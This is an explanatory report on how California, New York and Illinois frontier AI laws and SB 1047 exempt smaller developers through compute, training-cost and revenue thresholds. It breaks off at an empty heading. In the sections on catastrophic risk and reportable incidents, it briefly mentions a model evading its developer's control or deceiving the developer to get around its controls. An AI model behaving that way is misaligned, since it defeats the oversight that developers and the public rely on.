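# Size carve-outs for smaller developers in frontier AI law

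## What a size carve-out is

Frontier AI laws put duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. A company may have to publish a safety plan, report serious accidents to the state or, in Illinois, hire an outside auditor. These laws usually include size carve-outs, which exempt a developer from some, and sometimes all, of these duties because the developer or its model is below a stated size. Legislators have measured size by what a model cost to train, by the company's revenue, by its spending on AI development and, in the European Union, by ordinary small-business status.

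Suppose two companies in California train equally capable models, each with 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Company A had $600 million in revenue last year, while Company B is funded by investors and had almost no revenue. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers both (the full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Both companies must publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Both must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and neither may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

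Only Company A must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Only Company A must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Company B can lawfully release its model with a report that contains nothing about dangerous capabilities. The companies' duties differ only because of their sales last year, since their models are equal.

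### Training compute

The law covers both companies because of their training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a measure of total computation, not speed. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 FLOPs. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand of them working together would need about four months. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so splitting the work into stages doesn't lower a developer's total.

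Legislators care about what a model can do, but that is hard to define in a statute and impossible to test before the model exists, so they use compute as a proxy. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, wrote that compute is strongly correlated with capability for a given type of model, and that it is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, stresses that a developer can also estimate compute before training starts and so learn early whether a law will apply.

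Toner and Fist noted that compute thresholds also have the advantage of exempting smaller developers automatically, because the models that used the most compute at the time cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. In that sense, a compute threshold is a size carve-out even without a dollar figure.

Compute is only a rough sign of danger, though, because a model trained with more compute may not be more capable, and a more capable model may not be more dangerous. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. Developers also have a reason to keep the compute that counts toward the threshold low. Toner and Fist compared this with the American rule that banks report transactions above $10,000, which led people to break large payments into smaller ones. When crossing a threshold brings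 a sudden jump in duties, the incentive to stay just below it is called the cliff effect, and it can arise with any measure of size.

As training runs grow, a fixed threshold also comes to cover models well behind the leaders. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used 10^26 operations as a provisional reporting threshold, when that number was at or beyond the leading edge. "Frontier model" in the state laws is therefore a legal label for a general-purpose model above the threshold, wherever the actual frontier is. A general-purpose model must be trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so a model trained only on DNA or protein sequences would normally fall outside the definition, however much compute it used. The Biden order set a separate, much lower threshold of 10^23 for such models. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk"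 above 10^25, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can also designate models below it.

### Catastrophic risk

The three state laws define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

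- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Information that a person could find in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model of this kind does not count toward a catastrophe, and neither does lawful activity by the federal government. The amended law published by the New York State Senate adds that a fall in the value of a company's shares is not property damage, so a market crash alone would not reach the $1 billion threshold. Harm is counted per incident, so many small harms do not add up to a catastrophe.

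The definition of "catastrophic risk" has no revenue threshold. Company B's model can therefore pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, and Company B must not lie about that risk, even though it has no duty to assess it under a published framework. The definition covers only frontier models, however, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations cannot pose a "catastrophic risk" under these laws, whatever its capabilities.

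### Trigger, tier, exemption, relief

People use the word "exempt" for several arrangements that leave a small developer in quite different positions.

A trigger is the measured quantity, and the level of it, that brings a developer or model under a duty. The most important trigger in any law determines who is covered. In the state laws it is 10^26 operations, and a developer that has never started training a model above that level has no duties under them. A covered developer need not report incidents involving its models below that level, though California encourages it to. Under SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, a newly trained model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, so the bill would not have covered a less expensive model at all.

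A tier adds duties for some of the developers already covered. The $500 million revenue line in the state laws separates "large frontier developers," which have the added duties, from other frontier developers, which have only the basic ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state and international rules from a Washington think tank, mistakenly describes SB 53 as covering only models whose developers had at least $500 million in revenue. The statute also covers Company B, in the lower tier.

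An exemption removes a duty from someone who would otherwise owe it. New York's law has a clear example. It does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. This exemption does not depend on size, so a university with a budget in the billions qualifies as easily as a small college.

Relief keeps the duty in place but makes it easier to meet. In California, a developer can satisfy the reporting duty for new models by putting the required information in a system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a model. Developers of any size can do this, whereas the EU AI Act ties some relief to size, such as simplified technical documentation for small and medium-sized companies.

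A tier and an exemption can have the same effect when a law passes. "Large developers must hire an auditor" and "every developer must hire an auditor, except small ones" impose the requirement on the same firms. But if legislators later add a duty for all frontier developers, a clause like New York's, which exempts universities from the whole law, exempts them from the new duty too. Under a tier, the new duty applies to small firms unless legislators limit it to the upper tier.

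### The model or the company

Triggers also differ in whether they test the model or the company. A model-based trigger uses a measure such as the model's training compute or training cost, so equal models get equal treatment whoever built them. An entity-based trigger uses a measure such as the company's revenue or its spending on AI development, so the same model could carry heavy duties for one company and light ones for another. Companies A and B get the same result under a model-based trigger but different results under an entity-based one.

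The three state laws use both compute and revenue thresholds. Compute determines which developers are covered, and revenue determines their tier. New York's legislature first defined large developers by compute, then amended the law to use California's revenue test instead, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, instead combines two thresholds for compute spending, more than $5 million on a model and more than $100 million across the developer's models over the previous 12 months, according to CSIS.

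### Questions to ask of any carve-out

Four questions get most of the way to understanding one of these rules.

- What is measured? Revenue, profit, spending, investment raised and compute can each put the same two companies in a different order. The state laws use gross revenue, and they do not limit it to revenue from AI. A supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would be a large frontier developer on the strength of its groceries.
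- Over what period? The state laws look at the preceding calendar year. A company that first passes $500 million during 2027 becomes "large" on 1 January 2028, however fast it grew in between. Compute has no such window, because it accumulates over the life of the model.
- Whose figures count? The state laws add in affiliates, meaning any company that controls the developer, is under its control or shares a controlling owner with it. A laboratory with no sales inside a rich conglomerate is therefore large. A laboratory with a rich investor that does not control it stands alone.
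- Which duties disappear below the line? The answer can be everything, as with a model under SB 1047's cost figure, or a specific list. In Illinois a frontier developer below $500 million escapes the published framework and the annual independent audit, but it must still report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

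The California Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and recommend whether to change them. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training or deploying a model that the law will cover it, how complicated that determination is, and whether an outsider could check the answer. The existing compute and revenue tests meet these criteria unevenly. A developer can plan its compute in advance, but when it starts a long training run it may not know what its revenue will be by the end of the year. Outsiders can look up a listed company's revenue, but a private company's revenue and most developers' compute totals are often secret.

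### Two aims that conflict

Legislators include size carve-outs to spare challengers, the developers trying to compete with the leading laboratories. Compliance costs are largely fixed, so writing a framework or paying an auditor takes a bigger share of a small company's money than of a large one's. This aim is hard to reconcile with legislators' other aim of covering every dangerous model, because a model is no less dangerous when its developer has lower sales.

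In the opening findings of SB 53, the California legislature calls for tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." It also concedes that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. The phrase "smaller companies behind the frontier" combines two conditions, being small and being behind the frontier, and Company B meets only the first.

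### Which laws are in force

Of the three state laws, only California's is in force in December 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and registration for large frontier developers is already open (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), takes effect the same day as New York's law, but its framework and audit duties don't apply until 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The other measures are still bills, including the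 federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which two members of Congress proposed on 23 July 2026 and whose duties would vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). CSIS also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

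## Exempting models that cost less than $100 million to train

California's SB 1047 exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train, regardless of how wealthy the developer was. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later, arguing in part that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) put duties on the developers of "covered models". A new model was covered only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud compute when training began. The developer estimated this cost itself, and the estimate had to be reasonable.

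Because the law uses market prices, a company that trains on its own chips or gets a steep discount from a cloud provider cannot use its lower bill to qualify for the exemption. The price is fixed at the start of training, so later price changes don't move a model in or out of the law.

Only developers above the threshold had the following duties. Before training a model, they had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before release, they had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from 2026 they had to hire an outside auditor every year.

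### From "or" to "and"

The bill began with a much wider definition. The California Legislature's April 2024 text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of cost. It also covered a model trained with less compute if the developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

The words "in 2024" fixed the standard of performance at one date, so the bill would have covered cheaper and cheaper models as algorithms improved and developers needed less compute to reach that standard. It isn't clear that anyone intended this. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis from the start of April, describes the words as a leftover from earlier drafting that the bill's sponsor had agreed to delete, yet they are still in the bill's text of 16 April.

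That draft also had a "limited duty exemption" for weaker models. A developer could avoid most of the bill's requirements by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that its model had no hazardous capability, for example because it scored below an already exempt model on every relevant benchmark. Small developers would have relied on this test of their models' capabilities.

Startups and investors objected. Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) that better algorithms would let models trained with far less compute match one trained with 10^26 operations, so the threshold "would quickly expand" to cover small developers. That criticism is fair for the April draft, which also covered models that performed similarly to one trained above the threshold. It doesn't apply to a threshold based only on compute,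 because a model trained with far less compute would fall below it.

The sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, said he had never meant to regulate small developers. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), published on 20 May, he described the covered models as the most expensive ones, "today costing over $100 million dollars", and said he was considering changes to make clear that startups and academics faced no new requirements. Soon afterwards he made cost a legal condition. Transformer's *Wiener*, a news report on a town hall meeting, reports his announcement that a model would be covered only if it passed 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said. The same round of amendments removed the clause on similar performance. On 1 July, in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener gave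 the same reason, saying he was committed to not covering startups by accident.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, called this change "The Big Flip" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. He complained that the old definition would have grown stricter over time, while the new one would grow looser as compute got cheaper. He also thought little would be lost in practice, because the largest models would soon use far more than $100 million of compute, and a developer well behind them could have claimed the limited duty exemption anyway.

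The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed removing the limited duty exemption for harmless models because developers would have had to vouch for a model before it existed. The final bill dropped the exemption and defined covered models more narrowly, so the $100 million figure became the main protection for smaller developers.

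### What 10^26 operations cost

Cloud companies rent chips by the hour, so a developer has to convert operations into chip-hours and then into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, is still widely used by developers. If it sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a large training run, about 40% of its advertised peak for the usual 16-bit arithmetic, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million and the model is covered. Below $1.44 per chip-hour, it costs less than $100 million and the model is exempt.

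In 2024 most people expected the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million quickly. Mowshowitz cited rough estimates from that year of $70 million, or $110 million on older chips. A coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) objected that this would be unfair, because one company would train a model and stay regulated permanently, while a competitor could train an equal one six months later and be exempt.

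GPU rental prices have since risen. Ekrem Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices from 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023, a group that includes the H100, and from $2.12 to $5.45 for newer chips. Only the oldest chips got cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% jump in H100 rental prices, driven by demand for AI coding tools and open models. Rallies' *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour* puts the price after that jump at about $2.35 an hour.

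H100 rental prices also vary. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists prices from $1.49 an hour at the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 at Microsoft's Azure. Sandeep Narahari, in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, cites an aggregator's median of about $3.39. The table applies these prices to the same run of 10^26 operations, assuming that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

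| Price used | Per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for 2020–2023 chips, October 2024 (Sarı) | $1.35 | $94 million | No |
| Cheapest H100 listing, October 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | $1.49 | $103 million | Yes |
| Median for 2020–2023 chips, November 2026 (Sarı) | $1.60 | $111 million | Yes |
| H100 after the 40% rise (Rallies) | $2.35 | $163 million | Yes |
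| Aggregator's H100 median, 2026 (Narahari) | $3.39 | $235 million | Yes |
| Azure's H100 price, October 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | $6.98 | $485 million | Yes |

The two medians from Sarı are the most useful rows, though they are only a rough guide to H100 prices because the group includes slower chips. The same model is exempt at the October 2024 price but covered at the November 2026 price. If prices fell back to their 2024 level, a new model like it would be exempt.

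Newer chips show the same effect over a few weeks. The investor Tunguz reported in April 2026 that the rental price of Nvidia's B200 had risen from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95. If a B200 sustains 10^15 operations a second, again about 40% of its peak, 10^26 operations take 28 million chip-hours, which cost $64 million at the March price and $138 million at the April one. Of two developers who started identical runs six weeks apart, only the earlier would have been exempt. The coalition's objection was sound, but the later developer isn't always the one that gets the exemption.

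The threshold also depended on the developer's own estimate of cost. SB 1047 did not say which chips, providers or kind of contract to use for the "average market price". A developer close to the line had an incentive to choose the low end of the range, and the Attorney General could only argue that the choice was unreasonable. Cloud companies charge for time, so efficiency also affects the cost. If each of a developer's H100s sustains only 3 × 10^14 operations a second, 10^26 operations cost $125 million at $1.35 an hour. The more efficient developer in the table pays $94 million for the same computation, so only the less efficient developer would be audited.

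On these assumptions, whenever the price falls below $1.44 an hour, any model that costs more than $100 million to train also exceeds 10^26 operations, so only the cost condition matters. At $1 an hour, $100 million buys 1.44 × 10^26 operations, which becomes the effective compute threshold. At 50 cents, the threshold rises to 2.9 × 10^26. Mozilla (2024) warned the bill's authors in August that startups, researchers and universities would soon pass the compute threshold as computing advanced. Cheaper compute might well have taken them past 10^26 operations, but they would have stayed exempt until they spent $100 million on one model.

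SB 1047 would also have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year from 2026, using California's consumer price index. At 3% annual inflation, the $100 million threshold would reach about $134 million in a decade. Because the index tracks prices such as rent and groceries, the threshold would have risen even in years when compute got cheaper.

Penalties were also based on the cost of the model's training compute at market prices. The maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and 30% for later violations. For the $139 million run above, those maximums would be about $14 million and $42 million.

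a16z called the $100 million figure "largely meaningless". In a letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) claimed that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above it, and offered as evidence that several had raised well over $100 million from investors. Money raised is a poor guide to the compute cost of a single model, since it also pays for staff, experiments and several generations of product. According to the Assembly committee, the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used only about a tenth of the compute that the bill required.

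### Fine-tuning

Most small developers never train a large model from scratch. They fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on additional data. SB 1047's rule for when such a developer becomes responsible for the resulting model went through three versions.

In early June 2024, SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned model as new if the developer used more than 25% of the original model's compute. The Assembly committee replaced this with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, and in August Wiener added a cost condition of more than $10 million. Under the final text, fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model only if it met both conditions. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning compute would have no obligations.

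The $10 million condition had little effect at first. On H100s, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 21 million chip-hours, or $42 million at $2 an hour. The hourly price would have to fall below 48 cents before the cost condition exempted anyone who met the compute condition. The cost condition was meant to limit what the state could do later, since the agency in charge could lower the compute threshold but not the dollar threshold.

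The Assembly committee doubted whether it was workable to keep the original developer responsible for smaller modifications. OpenAI advised at the time that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). A leak put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. A startup could therefore change a model's behaviour with a tiny fraction of the compute that would make the startup responsible for the model.

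Read literally, the final wording also leaves out copies fine-tuned at low cost. It defines a "covered model derivative" to include a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $1 million is therefore neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, so nobody has duties for it. This was probably a drafting error, because the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model.

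### Which numbers an agency could change

SB 1047 required California's Government Operations Agency to update both compute thresholds, 10^26 operations for new models and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, by 1 January 2027 and annually after that. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve each change, and if the agency missed the first deadline, the original thresholds stayed in force. The agency had to keep the definition of covered models aimed at those that posed a significant risk of critical harm.

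It could not change the $100 million or $10 million threshold. The Assembly committee recognized that if the cost of a 10^26-operation training run dropped below $100 million and such models turned out to be dangerous, only the legislature could bring them back under the law.

The $100 million minimum also limited how far the agency could lower the compute threshold, though it could raise the threshold as far as the evidence justified. Suppose it found in 2027 that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could help people make biological weapons, and cut the threshold to that figure. At $2 an hour, a run of that size on H100s costs $42 million, so those models would still be exempt. At that price, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations, and the agency could not cover any model trained with less.

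### What the cost figure leaves out

Besides the final training run, a company developing a model pays for researchers, data licenses, people to rate answers, hundreds of small experiments and some large runs that it abandons halfway. In June 2024 Midha asked which of these costs counted toward the $100 million, and whether someone who fine-tuned another company's model had to include the cost of the base model.

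The final text counts only the cost of computing power, so salaries, data licences and payments to human raters are excluded, however large they are. Fine-tuning has its own threshold, so the base model's cost doesn't count towards it. But the text refers only to the computing power "used" to train the model, and does not specify whether that includes failed runs, experiments or the computing power used to generate artificial training data.

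Suppose a developer's final run takes 9 × 10^25 operations, after failed runs and experiments that took another 6 × 10^25. At $2 per H100-hour, the final run costs $125 million and the earlier work costs $83 million. If only the final run counts, the model is exempt because it is below 10^26 operations. If the earlier work also counts, the total is 1.5 × 10^26 operations and $208 million, so the model is covered.

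Compute used after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, raises a similar problem. Developers now follow pre-training with further training, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. If a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 more on reinforcement learning, the total exceeds the 10^26 threshold. But SB 1047 defined a developer as someone who performs a model's "initial training", and its fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already covered, so a lawyer could argue that this model never crossed any threshold. SB 53 later resolved the ambiguity in California by explicitly counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

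Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier proposed in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) that developers count all the technical costs and compute that go into a model, including discarded branches, data preparation and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs train the final one. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the teacher model, which Casper and colleagues say greatly improved V3, so the real cost was much higher. A law that accepted such figures would push developers to move spending into whatever category doesn't count. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, had recommended a narrower approach that counts only end-to-end training and leaves out discarded branches.

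Even Casper and colleagues exclude staff costs and hardware purchases from the cost of training a model. They would also let a developer exclude work done purely to reduce risks to society, because counting safety testing would discourage it. The developer could also exclude the cost of open models and datasets that it got free from others, which particularly helps small developers, who often start from open models. Casper and colleagues warn that without a limit on this last exclusion, a company could publish a half-finished model and then treat it as free. They suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months.

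They also disagree with how SB 1047 combined cost and compute, since it covered developers only if they exceeded both thresholds. They think exceeding either one should be enough, because a developer can trade one for the other. Data written by people is expensive but uses no compute, while data generated by a model is cheap but uses a lot.

Changing the "and" to "or" would not have been enough to get this benefit, because SB 1047 calculated cost by multiplying compute by a market price. The two conditions therefore measured nearly the same thing, and neither counted money spent on human-written data. A cost trigger adds independent information only if it includes costs other than compute. To document those costs, Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that regulators can audit, with reasons for each estimate and exclusion. This would add a burden on developers near the threshold,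 whom a carve-out is supposed to relieve.

### New York's first RAISE Act

The New York legislature reused the two thresholds from California's SB 1047 in June 2025, when it passed the first version of the RAISE Act as Senate Bill 6953-B. A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and its compute cost exceeded $100 million. The bill defined compute cost more narrowly than SB 1047 had, as the cost of the final training run at average published cloud prices in the United States, so failed runs and experiments did not count toward the $100 million.

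The bill also covered distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to give it similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if its compute cost exceeded $5 million. SB 1047 had no equivalent rule. A distilled model can cost far less than the larger model, so a test based only on its own cost would not cover it.

New York then added a test of the company. The duties fell on a "large developer", which had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Any company that had trained a full-size frontier model met the spending requirement, because that model alone cost more than $100 million, but the requirement made a difference to companies that only distilled. A startup that spent $6 million distilling another company's frontier model had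 made a frontier model but had no duties until its total passed $100 million, which would take 17 such models. A leading laboratory that spent the same $6 million on a small version of its own flagship was already a large developer, so its small model was covered from the start.

The exemption for academic research at universities was already in this first version, and it applied whatever a university spent on compute.

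## Exempting developers with revenue under $500 million

SB 53, which Wiener got through the legislature a year after the veto of SB 1047, has no training-cost test. The final text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), puts basic duties on every frontier developer and further duties on large ones, defined as those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

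The lower tier applies more broadly than SB 1047 would have, because frontier developers have the basic duties regardless of what their training runs cost. Some of these duties, such as protecting whistleblowers, apply as soon as training starts.

Most small AI companies fall outside both tiers because they fine-tune models that other companies trained. The definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so a startup that adapts someone else's frontier model with a little extra compute should not qualify. *More on SB 53*, an essay written shortly before the bill passed, reads the text this way. A commenter on the essay objected that a model's total also includes "the original training run", which might bring the startup in. The essay's reading fits the wording better, but it is open to dispute. In *New York’s Frontier AI Law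 Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law firm Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether New York's nearly identical definition covers them.

### From $100 million to $500 million

In early July 2025, all of SB 53's duties fell on "large developers", meaning anyone who had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. On 16 July the Assembly's privacy committee, with Wiener's agreement, added a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million.

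*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for that hearing, gives two reasons. One came from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto. Its June 2025 report had concluded that compute works best as an initial filter, an easy way to find companies that may deserve more scrutiny. The other reason was to spare smaller startups. The $100 million figure came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had mentioned it in a proposal for transparency rules nine days earlier.

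The Working Group's point about filters supports having a second test, but not a revenue test. Once a filter has picked out the developers of the biggest models, the useful next step is to find out which of those models are dangerous, and a company's revenue doesn't help with that. The same report also warned against tests of company size, arguing that small firms can build influential and risky models, and that a company-wide figure can catch big firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. Sparing startups is a better reason for a revenue test, because revenue is at least a rough guide to what a company can afford.

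Under the July version, a developer with revenue of $100 million or less had no obligations. Amendments of 5 September raised the threshold to $500 million and created the lower tier. A second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 11 September, lists the higher threshold among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Others included removing independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis gives no reason for the specific figure of $500 million, so it looks like the result of bargaining.

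The September changes moved a frontier developer with $300 million in revenue from the full set of duties to the basic set, and one with $50 million from no duties to the basic set. The committee said the aim was stricter transparency rules for better-resourced companies and a baseline for everyone else.

Anthropic supported the bill and, in its letter to the committee, praised the exemptions for smaller companies because they are "less likely to develop powerful models". This is a good argument for the compute test but not for the revenue threshold, which matters only to companies that have already trained, or begun to train, a powerful model (one above 10^26 operations).

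The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected that the bill should consider the model's risk and ignore the developer's size. They quoted the Working Group's warning and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. But *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) points out that DeepSeek's models at the time fell below the compute threshold, so SB 53 would have missed them whatever DeepSeek's revenue. The trade groups' principle was sound, but their example is evidence against the compute threshold rather than the revenue threshold.

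### Duties in each tier

The table shows who owes what under SB 53.

| Duty in California | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
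| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing safety staff who report dangers or violations, and tell them their rights | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
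| Run an anonymous channel for safety staff to report dangers | No | Yes |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Singer and Phillips-Robins write that only large developers must report incidents, but the statute puts that duty on every frontier developer.

The bar for a reportable incident is high. A developer must report actual harm from a catastrophic risk, or a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, counts only if it results in death or injury. In the July version, any unauthorised access to the weights was an incident.

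This change matters most for smaller developers. A large frontier developer must at least describe in its framework how it protects unreleased weights, but a smaller one does not have to describe its security. If someone steals a smaller developer's model, the developer does not have to tell the state until a person is hurt.

The most important duty that smaller developers escape is the framework requirement. In its framework, a company must explain how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what protections it then applies, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. SB 53 lets the developer decide the content but requires it to follow what it has written. A smaller developer can voluntarily publish a safety policy and later abandon it without breaking this rule, although the ban on misleading statements limits what it can claim in the meantime.

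### Duties without penalties

SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. They cover failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident and breaking one's own framework. Smaller frontier developers have some of these duties too, but the penalty clause begins "A large frontier developer that", and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Company B, the startup with almost no revenue, would not be fined under SB 53 even if it released a frontier model without publishing anything, concealed a fatal accident and misled the public about the model's risks.

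Neither committee analysis explains the gap. In July the bill regulated only large developers, so a penalty for large developers covered every developer with duties. The September amendments added duties for a lower tier of developers but no penalty for violating them. That may have been an oversight, but legislators in New York and Illinois later wrote the same limit into their own laws.

Duties that carry no penalty still have some force, which for smaller developers comes mostly from employees. SB 53 protects safety staff who report their employer's violations to the Attorney General, including violations of unpenalised duties. Employees can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation. A court can order the company to stop while the case continues, and can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the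 company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. *More on SB 53* calls this a "layoff shield" and warns that employees with weak claims could use it to delay dismissals for months.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A startup with no framework may have nobody with that job. The protection also excludes contractors. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

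SB 53's whistleblower chapter covers more models than the rest of the law because its definition of catastrophic risk refers to any general-purpose model, including those trained with less than 10^26 operations. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company's own reporting duties don't cover those models.

Public pressure works best on the duty to publish a basic report for each new model and worst on the duty to report incidents. Anyone can see that a report is missing from a developer's website. An unreported accident is much harder to notice, and the state's annual summary of incidents will be anonymous. But incident reports are far more useful for safety than the basic reports, which list things like languages and release dates.

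Other laws may fill part of the gap. California's unfair competition law lets the Attorney General sue over business practices that break other statutes, and it might apply here, though SB 53 doesn't mention it. A person injured in an accident could also sue under ordinary liability rules. Companies that want large customers or a stock market listing usually have to confirm that they comply with the law, which gives them a reason to take duties seriously even when those duties carry no fine.

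The fines are modest even for large developers. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million line. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to about $14 million for a first violation involving a $139 million training run. A leading developer probably follows its published framework more to protect its reputation than to avoid a fine, so exempting smaller developers from fines matters less than exempting them from publishing commitments that outsiders can hold them to.

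### New York adopts the same line

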